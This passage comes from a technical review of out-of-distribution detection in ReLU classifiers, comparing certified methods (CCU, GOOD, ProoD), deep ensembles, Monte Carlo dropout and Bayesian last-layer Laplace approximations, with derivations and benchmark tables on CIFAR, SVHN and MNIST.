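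CCU lost little ordinary performance on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network and 4.7% for Outlier Exposure. Its AUROC was 0.982 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100 images, slightly below Outlier Exposure's 0.988 and 0.953. On the harder task of classifying CIFAR-100, the error rose from 23.3% to 25.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of no loss in accuracy.

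### Why CCU's guarantee does not reach real images

Work on adversarial inputs usually considers a box in which every pixel may change by at most a fixed radius. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculated what CCU guarantees in such boxes. To cover a box, CCU's bound needs a ball of radius r · √(dλ₁), where r is the pixel radius, d is the number of pixel values and λ₁ is the largest variance of the training images in any direction. For small colour photographs, √d is about 55 and λ₁ is also large. The ball is then so big that, even around uniform noise, CCU's proved upper bound on confidence exceeds its confidence on every test image, so its guaranteed AUROC is 0.

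For noise, the only problem is that the bound is loose, since attacks within the boxes left CCU's AUROC at 1.000. But for a CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack with a pixel radius of 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness steps, reduced CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 0.930 to 0.233. The Gaussians are too crude to distinguish one kind of photograph from another.

### GOOD: pushing intervals through the network

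Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), which bounds the confidence of the network itself. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which other researchers developed to certify that small changes to an image cannot alter its label. IBP replaces each unit's value with a lower and an upper limit.

The calculation starts with the input box, so a pixel of value 0.5 and a radius of 0.01 give the limits 0.49 and 0.51. In each layer, positive weights pass on limits of the same kind and negative weights swap them:

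upper = W⁺ · (previous upper) + W⁻ · (previous lower) + bias

lower = W⁺ · (previous lower) + W⁻ · (previous upper) + bias

W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1, no bias, and two inputs that both lie between 0.4 and 0.6 has an output between 0.2 and 0.8. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on its output. Repeating these steps gives limits for every unit in the feature vector and takes about as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

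The limits from interval bound propagation (IBP) are always valid but can be very loose, because IBP doesn't track how units depend on each other. If two units both equal the same pixel value, their difference is always 0, but for a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP only limits the difference to between −0.2 and 0.2. This looseness can accumulate from layer to layer.

At the output, GOOD bounds the gaps between logits directly instead of bounding the logits one at a time. Let D_kj be the upper limit on the lead of class k over class j, with D_kk = 0. Then

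confidence ≤ the largest value, over all classes k, of 1 / (sum over j of exp(−D_kj))

If no class can lead another by more than 0.5 anywhere in the box, confidence with ten classes is at most 0.155.

Training makes these limits small around outliers. The loss is

average over training images x of −log p_y(x) + κ · average over outliers z of log(1 + D_max(z)²/2)

where D_max(z) is the largest D_kj in the box around z. Early in training D_max can be enormous, and the logarithm keeps it from drowning the ordinary loss. When D_max is small, the term is close to D_max²/2, which keeps pushing the gaps towards zero. Even with this precaution, adding the full outlier term at the start makes the network collapse to uniform predictions on everything, so Bitterwolf and colleagues raise κ and the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the data.

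For a version called GOOD₁₀₀, they apply this loss to all the outliers in each batch. It gave these results:

| Classifier and radius | Accuracy | OOD images | AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 98.7% | Grey CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 98.7% | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.033 |
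| SVHN house numbers, 0.03 | 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| SVHN house numbers, 0.03 | 96.3% | Smooth noise | 0.967 | 0.735 |

An ordinary network of the same design reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 95.5% on SVHN. The guarantees are impressive on SVHN, where the outliers used in training were natural photographs, which look nothing like the house numbers.

When trained on CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ had an AUROC of only 0.700 for detecting CIFAR-100 images, worse than an ordinary network's 0.843. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering, and the network can satisfy the loss on those pictures only by becoming less confident on its own classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore introduced GOOD₈₀, which sorts each batch of outliers by their bounds, applies the full loss to the easiest 80%, and sets the radius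 to zero for the rest. This recovers much of the ordinary AUROC, but the network's average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images is only 0.641, compared with 0.951 for the ordinary network.

Certifying low confidence around outliers reduces accuracy far less than certifying labels around training images. On CIFAR-10, an IBP network trained to certify labels reached 71.2% accuracy with a slightly smaller radius, while GOOD₈₀ reached 90.1%, the same as an ordinary network with the same architecture. The main limitation is that IBP's bounds are too loose for deep networks, so GOOD needs shallow ones, which are about five percentage points less accurate than a standard residual network on CIFAR-10. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the published settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

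### ProoD: certifying a small discriminator instead

Meinke and colleagues avoided this limitation by separating the certificate from the classifier. Their method, ProoD, trains a small second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability q(x) that an input belongs to the task. The final prediction is

p(y|x) = q(x) · s_y(x) + (1 − q(x)) · 1/K

This is CCU's formula with a learned discriminator in place of the Gaussian densities. Since s_y(x) is at most 1, confidence anywhere in a box is at most q_max + (1 − q_max)/K, where q_max is the proved upper limit on q in that box. If q_max is 0.05 and there are ten classes, confidence cannot exceed 0.145. This limit holds for any classifier output, so the classifier can be a deep network of any design.

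The discriminator has five weight layers and a single output g(x), with q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x))). Its training uses g itself on training images and IBP's upper bound on g over a box of radius 0.01 around each outlier. ProoD trains more stably than GOOD and works with any number of classes because it needs only this one bound, whereas GOOD has to bound a gap for every pair of classes. The discriminator then stays fixed while the classifier trains with Outlier Exposure on the combined prediction.

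The discriminator's loss treats ordinary inputs and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes q too low on ordinary inputs. After training the discriminator, Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to g, which controls the balance between the guarantee and ordinary performance. Adding Δ multiplies the odds that an input belongs to the task by exp(Δ), about 20 for the Δ of 3 that they chose on CIFAR-10. In the example above, this would raise the limit on q from 0.05 to 0.51 and the bound on confidence from 0.145 to 0.56.

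### How a sign constraint removes asymptotic overconfidence

A ReLU discriminator could itself assign distant inputs a probability near 1 of belonging to the task. To prevent this, Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in its output layer to be negative. The last hidden layer uses plain ReLU, so its outputs are never negative.

As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor a, it eventually stays in one linear region, where the discriminator's last hidden layer equals aUx + d for a fixed matrix U and vector d. The entries of this layer are never negative, however large a becomes, so no entry of Ux can be negative. If at least one entry of Ux is positive, the corresponding hidden unit grows without limit. The output layer multiplies that unit by a negative weight, so g falls towards minus infinity and q tends to 0. The prediction then tends to 1/K for every class, even though the underlying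 classifier may be approaching certainty. The constant Δ does not affect this limit.

The argument fails if Ux is zero, because the hidden units then stop changing and q settles at some fixed value. The theorem therefore does not cover such rays. Meinke and colleagues looked for counterexamples by using gradient ascent to find directions in which g stays high, but q still fell to 0 in all 100 directions they found. CCU's theorem has no such exception, so its guarantee in the limit is slightly stronger.

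### The three methods compared

The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers that use 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, with a pixel radius of 0.01. All the rows except CCU's come from Meinke and colleagues, who tested on 1,000 images from each outside set. CCU's row comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, whose shallower network explains its lower accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Guaranteed, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN | Guaranteed, SVHN |
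|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 95.5% | 0.961 | 0 | 0.992 | 0 |
| CCU | 91.6% | 0.930 | 0 | 0.971 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 0.872 | 0.425 | 0.942 | 0.375 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 0.707 | 0.545 | 0.749 | 0.563 |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.960 | 0.419 | 0.995 | 0.488 |

ProoD matches Outlier Exposure on ordinary measures and adds a guarantee about as good as GOOD₈₀'s, with relatively little overhead. Its discriminator takes up 11 MB, less than a third of the classifier's size, and trains in about 16 hours on one graphics card, compared with over four hours for the classifier. The discriminator also works with an existing classifier without retraining it, although the guarantees are then usually weaker.

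The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn the collection because of offensive labels. ProoD's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images falls to 0.898 and its guaranteed AUROC rises to 0.461 when the outliers come from OpenImages, another photograph collection. A CIFAR-100 classifier does worse, with 77.2% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.766 on CIFAR-10 images and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.173. On full-size ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, ProoD's accuracy is 97.3%, and its AUROC on photographs of flowers is 0.969, with 0.575 guaranteed.

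A guaranteed AUROC below 0.5 can still be useful, because the test lets an attacker alter every OOD image but no in-distribution image. In the same test, an attack reduced Outlier Exposure's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images to 0.060. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 under attack, because AUROC usually counts ties as half, but it can't distinguish unaltered images either. The guarantee is therefore valuable only if the detector also performs well without an attack.

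Certificates also remain valid when better attacks are found. ATOM, which searches for the hardest outliers during training, detected outliers almost perfectly under attack in its published tests. But when Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 0.01, a third of the one used in its training, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.937 to 0.144. In ProoD's main results, the AUROC under the strongest attack was never more than 0.014 above the guaranteed AUROC, so a better attack or a tighter proof would change little.

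### What a certificate leaves open

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system has to choose one. Meinke and colleagues therefore calculated FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images for ProoD's CIFAR-10 classifier (trained with OpenImages). Without manipulation, 48.0% of the images pass as in-distribution. With manipulation, the proven upper bound is 99.9%, and attacks got 99.7% through. They concluded that no method available at the time could give a useful guarantee on FPR95.

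The training also doesn't guarantee low confidence around new kinds of outlier. One can calculate an upper bound on confidence around any image, including one from an unfamiliar source, but that bound may be high. The handwritten letters are the clearest example. GOOD₁₀₀ had never seen letters, yet its average confidence on them was 0.271, compared with 0.915 for an ordinary network. But its average proved bound around them was 0.992, which guarantees almost nothing. An attack reduced the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.538, so the true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed 0.033 and 0.538.

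Guarantees can also be weak for simple inputs such as uniform noise. The discriminator in ProoD's CIFAR-10 model, which was trained on OpenImages photographs, barely separated uniform noise from CIFAR-10 images on its own (AUROC 0.538), and the whole model's guaranteed AUROC on noise was 0.350. CCU certifies low confidence in large balls around uniform noise, but its guarantees around photographs are useless.

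*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee about false alarms, meaning familiar inputs flagged as outliers, rather than about confidence. Its detector, WARDEN, keeps a store of suspected outliers that it updates as inputs arrive. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the outliers, but it does not limit how many outliers the detector misses. In the paper's test, the attacker moved each outlier's features towards those of the nearest familiar example. The average false-alarm rate never rose above its starting value of 0.058, but the share of outliers detected fell from 0.615 to 0.216 when the features moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.004 at three quarters.

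## Do deep ensembles and dropout cure the problem?

Training on outliers and certifying low confidence both require someone to choose examples of unfamiliar inputs, but deep ensembles and dropout need only the ordinary training data. These two methods average several predictions for each input, in the hope that the predictions will differ wherever the training data did not determine them.

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of M networks (often five) with the same architecture. The networks start from different random weights and see the training examples in different orders, so they finish training with different weights. The ensemble's probability for a class is the average of its members' probabilities.

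Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and is normally turned off after training. Monte Carlo dropout (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) leaves it on, runs each input through the same network several times with a new random selection (a mask) each time, and averages the predictions.

### Confidence tends to a share of votes

Each member of an ensemble is a ReLU network, so by the scaling theorem it becomes certain of one class at ax as a grows, for almost every input x. Call that class the member's vote. Each member has its own exceptional inputs, but finitely many sets of zero volume still have zero volume together. For almost every x, the averaged probability of class k therefore tends to

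(number of members that vote for class k) / M

and confidence tends to the largest of these shares. If five members split four to one, it settles at 0.8. If all five agree, it tends to 1, as it would for a single network.

The same argument works for dropout. A fixed mask multiplies some units by 0 and the rest by a constant. This is an affine operation, so the masked network is another ReLU network with its own vote. (A mask that removes the whole last hidden layer leaves only the output biases and violates the theorem's condition, but this is extremely rare in a layer with hundreds of units.) Confidence tends to the largest share of the sampled masks' votes that any class receives.

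Uniform confidence would require every class to get the same number of votes. This is impossible with five members and ten classes, because some class always gets at least one vote and confidence can't settle below 0.2. Ten members would have to choose ten different classes, which training doesn't encourage because each member only minimises its own loss on the same data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which applies ensembles to engineering simulations, points out that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, and that members with highly correlated solutions show little uncertainty even when they share a mistake.

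The benefit also depends on averaging the members' probabilities, as is usual, rather than their logits. An average of piecewise linear functions is piecewise linear, so an ensemble that averages logits is equivalent to one larger ReLU network. Its confidence tends to 1 far from the training data, however much its members disagree.

### Which uncertainty scores level off

An ensemble offers other scores besides confidence. Ulmer and Cinà proved a result about four of them:

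- confidence;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), which is 0 for a certain prediction and log K for a uniform one;
- class variance, meaning the variance of each class's probability across members, averaged over the classes;
- mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats mutual information as a measure of an ensemble's diversity, because it is zero when all members make the same prediction.

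As in the single-network result, only one coordinate of the input grows. If V has no zero entries in the final region of any ensemble member or dropout mask, all four scores converge to fixed values. The proof uses the chain rule to write the slope of a class probability as the softmax's sensitivity to the logits times the slopes of the logits. The logit slopes are constant in the final region, but the sensitivity shrinks exponentially as the logits move apart, so the product tends to zero. The slopes of scores computed from these probabilities therefore also tend to zero.

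This shows that the scores stop changing, but not that they stop at a low level of uncertainty. The votes determine the level. For five members and ten classes, the limits (with natural logarithms) are:

| Votes | Confidence | Entropy | Mutual information | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.048 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.080 |

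Entropy and mutual information coincide because each member's own entropy tends to 0. When all members predict the same class, all four scores are the same as for a training image that every member classifies with certainty, so no threshold on any of them can separate the far-away input from the training image.

The theorem doesn't cover scores computed before the softmax. In the final regions, each member's logits grow in proportion to a, so if the members' slopes differ, the variance of a logit across members grows in proportion to a². The softmax discards this disagreement, but methods that put a Gaussian distribution over the weights use the growing variance.

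Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on the two interleaved crescents, with 500 training points and networks of three or four hidden layers of 25 units. They mapped the scores over the plane and found open-ended regions of constant uncertainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. Class variance hardly changed anywhere. Mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but with dropout a band of low uncertainty continued well past the data. An ordinary ensemble reduced this band, and an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ, almost eliminated it. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that dropout explores variations on one solution, while separately trained networks often reach different ones. They left open how the final level of uncertainty depends on the members' diversity, and a two-class problem in the plane gives little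 idea of how often networks disagree about images.

### What ensembles do on real images

Ensembles have a good reputation on ordinary benchmarks. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls them the de facto gold standard, citing several comparisons in which they beat approximate Bayesian methods on calibration, accuracy and OOD detection. It adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

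*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares the methods on the same network, an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs. The ensemble raised accuracy from the single network's 94.1% to 95.2%. With SVHN house numbers as the OOD set, AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.924 and FPR95 fell from 0.318 to 0.199. Monte Carlo dropout also improved on the single network.

Meinke and Hein got much less consistent results when they compared a single network with a five-member ensemble and with dropout over seven passes. The table gives AUROC.

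| Training set | OOD images | Single network | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.903 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.832 | 0.592 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.763 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 0.933 | 0.366 | 0.620 |

They concluded that dropout is not useful for OOD detection. I would not put much weight on that, because they ran dropout on an older architecture (VGG) that misclassified 11.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.6% for the single ResNet. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its members trained on slightly adversarial images, and its CIFAR-10 error was 6.7%. On SVHN, where the ensemble was more accurate than the single network, it was also better at detecting every set of OOD photographs.

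The last row shows a clearer failure. An AUROC of 0.366 means that the CIFAR-100 ensemble was usually more confident on noise than on its own test images. Averaging can't lower the confidence when all the members confidently predict the same class.

A single network can outperform an ensemble of five. In *Courtroom Analogy* (2026), a single network with a different output structure scored 91.6 out of 100 at detecting SVHN images after training on CIFAR-10, against 84.8 for a five-member ensemble. The two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100 images (89.3 and 89.2).

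These gains are compatible with the vote-share limit. House numbers and photographs stay within the valid range of pixel values, where the softmax has often not saturated and each member can still spread probability over several classes. Far along a ray, each member's softmax has saturated, and the averaged prediction depends only on how the members' votes split. A good AUROC on SVHN is therefore weak evidence of how the members will vote on a heavily scaled input.

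### Does disagreement add anything to one larger network?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separated the two sources of uncertainty. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared class probabilities, which gives an exact decomposition:

uncertainty of the ensemble = variance among members + average uncertainty of the members

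If disagreement between ensemble members provides information beyond their individual uncertainty, members should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones about which they are equally uncertain individually. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on the shifted test sets overall, but the members' individual uncertainty accounted for the rise: after matching inputs by the members' average uncertainty, the difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

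They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The similarity is about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal quality.

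The shifted test sets in this study contain the same classes as the training data, photographed or processed differently, so they test how ensembles cope with covariate shift. The result is good evidence against treating disagreement among ensemble members as a separate detector of missing training data, but it may not hold for OOD inputs from new classes, such as a house number or an unknown animal.

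In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) analysed random-feature regression, in which the hidden layer is random and fixed and training adjusts only the output layer. They proved that when each model has more hidden units than there are training examples, the average of infinitely many models equals a single, infinitely wide model. Each member is therefore the wide model plus an error due to its limited width. Averaging cancels these errors, and the variance among members measures their size, which need not depend on how much data lies nearby.

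The proof covers only models that predict a number, and one of its assumptions fails for exact ReLU features, although it holds for arbitrarily close approximations of them. In experiments with small neural networks on housing data, ensembles performed about as well as single large networks with the same total number of parameters.

A larger network can sometimes replace an ensemble on ordinary data, but not on heavily scaled inputs. There, an ensemble whose members predict different classes stays below full confidence, while a single ReLU network almost never does. Dern and colleagues' equivalence between ensembles and larger networks concerns averaged raw outputs, and a classifier ensemble that averaged logits would lose its advantage on scaled inputs.

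However, the advantage may shrink as networks grow. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) reports that disagreement between ensemble members collapses as models become larger, from small networks to ResNets and vision transformers. He suggests that a large network already acts as an ensemble of smaller ones, so several large networks give nearly equal results, like several averages of the same quantity. He recovered some of the lost disagreement by extracting diverse sub-models from a large network. If larger members also vote unanimously more often on scaled inputs, the ensemble will behave more like a single overconfident network.

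Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve a network, partly because it isn't always easy to train a single model that performs equally well. Using more members or more elaborate ones doesn't always give a clear gain. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles whose members each had a distribution over their weights. The latter detected OOD inputs better, but with 10 or 20 members they performed worse on familiar data.

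### What the averaging costs

An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation to train, M times the memory to store and M evaluations for every input. Training needs no special loss, and the members can train independently in parallel. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run and one set of weights, but it takes a separate forward pass for each dropout mask. If dropout affects only the last few layers, the earlier layers run only once per input.

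Several methods share weights between ensemble members to save compute and memory. BatchEnsemble keeps one main set of weights and gives each member a small number of its own. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, ensembles of separately trained networks did best on every benchmark, and BatchEnsemble's disagreement was closer to a single network's than to a true ensemble's. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) goes further, rounding the weights of one trained language model to fewer bits and comparing the copies. If the copies used ReLU units, each would still approach certainty as an input is scaled up, and copies that share nearly all their weights are unlikely to disagree.

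## What does a Bayesian last layer change?

A Bayesian last layer treats the output layer's weights as uncertain and calculates how much the logit would vary across the weight settings that are plausible given the training data. If the variation is large compared with the logit, the predicted probability moves towards chance. The method needs only one network, and it uses the growing uncertainty about the logits far from the training data, which is lost in an ensemble's softmax.

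An ordinary trained network is a point estimate, a single setting of the weights that the classifier treats as certain. A Bayesian method instead uses a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig argue that ignoring uncertainty about the weights is the main cause of the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues had proved.

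### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The exact posterior of a neural network has no usable formula. The Laplace approximation, which dates from the eighteenth century, replaces it with a Gaussian. For two classes, the last layer can have a single weight vector w and a single logit f = w · φ, where φ is the feature vector. The probability of the first class is then σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)). The approximation takes three steps:

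1. Train the network as usual, with a penalty on large weights, and call the resulting last-layer weights μ. The penalty is equivalent to assuming beforehand that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ₀², called the prior variance.
2. Compute the curvature of the loss at μ, meaning the matrix A of its second derivatives with respect to the last-layer weights. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the loss nearby is approximately its value at μ plus ½(w − μ)ᵀA(w − μ).
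3. Take the exponential of minus the loss, which is proportional to the posterior. With the approximation from step 2, this is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ = A⁻¹.

The training data enter through the curvature, which is A = H + I/σ₀². Each training example adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ to H, where p is its predicted probability and φ its feature vector. In a direction of feature space where the training examples produce curvature h, the variance of the weights is

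σ₀² / (1 + σ₀²h)

When many training features lie along a direction, h is large and the variance is small. When none do, h is zero and the variance stays at σ₀². The uncertainty therefore stays high only for weights that the data did not determine.

### The softened logit

For a given input, the logit f now has a Gaussian distribution with mean m = μ · φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The prediction is the average of σ(f) over this distribution, which has no exact formula. The standard approximation replaces σ(f) with Φ(cf), where the probit function Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The two curves are very close when c = √(π/8), the value that gives them the same slope at zero.

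With this replacement the average is easy to compute. Φ(cf) is the probability that cf − ε is positive, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Since f is Gaussian as well, cf − ε is Gaussian with mean cm and variance 1 + c²v, and the probability that it is positive is Φ(cm/√(1 + c²v)). Converting back from Φ to σ gives

probability of the first class ≈ σ(z), with z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

Without uncertainty, the variance v is 0 and z is the ordinary logit. A larger v pulls z towards 0 and the probability towards one half. The denominator is always positive, so z has the same sign as m, and the more probable class and the accuracy stay the same. Monte Carlo dropout can change both, because averaging over masks can move the decision boundary.

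### Why confidence levels off

Along a ray ax, the feature vector in the final linear region is aUx + c for a fixed matrix U and vector c. The logit's mean grows in proportion to a and its variance in proportion to a², so the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation approaches a constant, and so does z.

The table shows the confidence for a logit with mean 2a, first for the point estimate and then for two choices of variance.

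| Scale a | Point estimate | Variance 4a² | Variance 100a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.578 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.579 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.579 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.831 | 0.579 |

Confidence still rises with distance in all three columns, but with a Gaussian over the weights it has a ceiling below 1. Confidence would approach one half in the limit only if the variance grew faster than a², and a later remedy achieves this with cubic growth.

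Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, for a two-class ReLU network with a Gaussian over its last-layer weights, every input x satisfies

limit of the confidence at ax ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min/8) )

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The proof bounds the limit of z, which is |μ · Ux| divided by √(π/8 · (Ux)ᵀΣ(Ux)). The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖Ux‖, the denominator is at least √(πλ_min/8) · ‖Ux‖, and ‖Ux‖ cancels. They also proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the network's weights, using a linear approximation of the logit as a function of those weights.

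The bound is weaker than it looks because the same two inequalities hold for any feature vector, so it limits confidence on the training images as well as far away. If a classifier remains 99% confident about some familiar image, its bound must be at least 0.99. A large standard deviation relative to the mean in a ray's own direction lowers confidence on that ray, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

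The Gaussian also doesn't have to be a posterior to limit confidence far from the data. When Kristiadi and colleagues gave the weights the same variance in every direction, confidence there still settled at a constant below 1. But predictions near the training data lost their structure, because such a Gaussian contains no information about where the data lie.

### More than two classes

The theorem covers only two classes, and according to the paper that proves it, extending it is not straightforward even with the known approximations for several classes. The voting argument for ensembles gives a qualitative version for several classes if the softmax is averaged exactly over the Gaussian, with each draw of the weights counted as one ensemble member. If the feature vector keeps growing, the averaged confidence tends to the largest share of draws that favour the same class. That share is below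 1 when Σ has positive variance in every direction, because every class then wins some draws.

The two-class example confirms this. With mean 2a and standard deviation 2a, the share of draws with a positive logit is 0.841, close to the 0.831 from the probit formula. With standard deviation 10a, both values are 0.579. But a share below 1 can still be 0.999, so the argument does not guarantee a useful level of confidence for any particular network.

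### Choosing the prior variance

The prior variance σ₀² controls how much the method softens predictions. As σ₀² goes to zero, the Gaussian shrinks to a point and the predictions return to those of the original overconfident network. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence never rises as σ₀² grows. This holds for every input, so a very large σ₀² also gives the network low confidence on images like those in its training data.

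One can choose σ₀² to maximise the probability of the correct labels on held-out data, but this doesn't test the choice on inputs far from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues instead balanced high probability for the correct labels on held-out images against high entropy on images of uniform noise, weighting the noise term at 0.25. Their method therefore uses auxiliary outliers, but only to set σ₀². Their most impressive results are on scaled uniform noise, which differs from the noise used for tuning only in its scale.

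### What the tests found

For two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes that a classifier confuses most in each dataset, with uniform noise multiplied by 100 as the inputs far from the training data. On the CIFAR-10 pair, a Bayesian last layer reduced MMC on this noise from 0.989 to 0.506, almost exactly chance, and raised AUROC from 0.113 to 0.995. It also reduced MMC on the ordinary test images from 0.963 to 0.764. With temperature scaling, MMC on the noise was still 0.976.

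With all the classes, they multiplied the noise by 2,000. The table compares the point estimate with a Laplace approximation of the last layer.

| Training set | OOD images | MMC, point estimate | MMC, Laplace | AUROC, point estimate | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | Scaled noise | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.119 | 0.996 |
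| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.704 | 0.434 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.535 | 0.427 | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.892 | 0.920 |

On three of the four training sets, the method turns a detector that fails completely on scaled noise into a nearly perfect one, but it fails on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the architecture and training may have left the Gaussian with too little variance, which would keep the softened logit large. The MNIST network was LeNet, a small, older design, while the others were ResNets. A Kronecker-factored approximation over all layers did much better on the MNIST noise (MMC 0.556, AUROC 0.973), but worse than the last-layer version on the other three sets.

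The improvement on real images was much smaller. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 0.625 to 0.459, but its confidence on its own test images also fell, from 0.971 to 0.928. AUROC rose by only 0.006. Applying the Laplace approximation to networks trained with ACET or Outlier Exposure generally improved them further, especially on scaled inputs.

### What it costs

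Fitting the last-layer approximation to the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, with no retraining. Predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the point estimate. The all-layer version took 151 seconds because it ran the network with 20 sampled sets of weights. The last-layer version computes the features once and treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

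Inverting the curvature matrix takes most of the computation in a Bayesian last layer. With two classes and 2,048 features, the matrix has 2,048 rows. With K classes there are K times as many weights, so a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier would need a matrix with over two million rows. Kronecker factoring approximates this large matrix as the Kronecker product of two smaller ones, one with a row per class and one with a row per feature.

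### Why the last layer became the default

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) compared many versions of the Laplace approximation and introduced a software library for them. It recommends applying the approximation to only the last layer, after training. This takes less computation than treating all the weights as uncertain, and it typically performed better because the all-layer version tended to underfit, meaning it fitted even the training data poorly.

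Sampling weights from the Gaussian and running the full network with each sample causes underfitting. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) explains that the Gaussian describes the loss only near the trained weights, and that the nonlinear layers can shift the average prediction when the sampled weights differ from the trained ones. A common remedy, which *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) credits to Foong and colleagues (2019), replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, so the average logit stays at the point estimate.

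But according to *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), this linear approximation can be poor far from the training data, where overconfidence is worst. A last-layer method avoids this problem because the logits are exactly linear in the last-layer weights.

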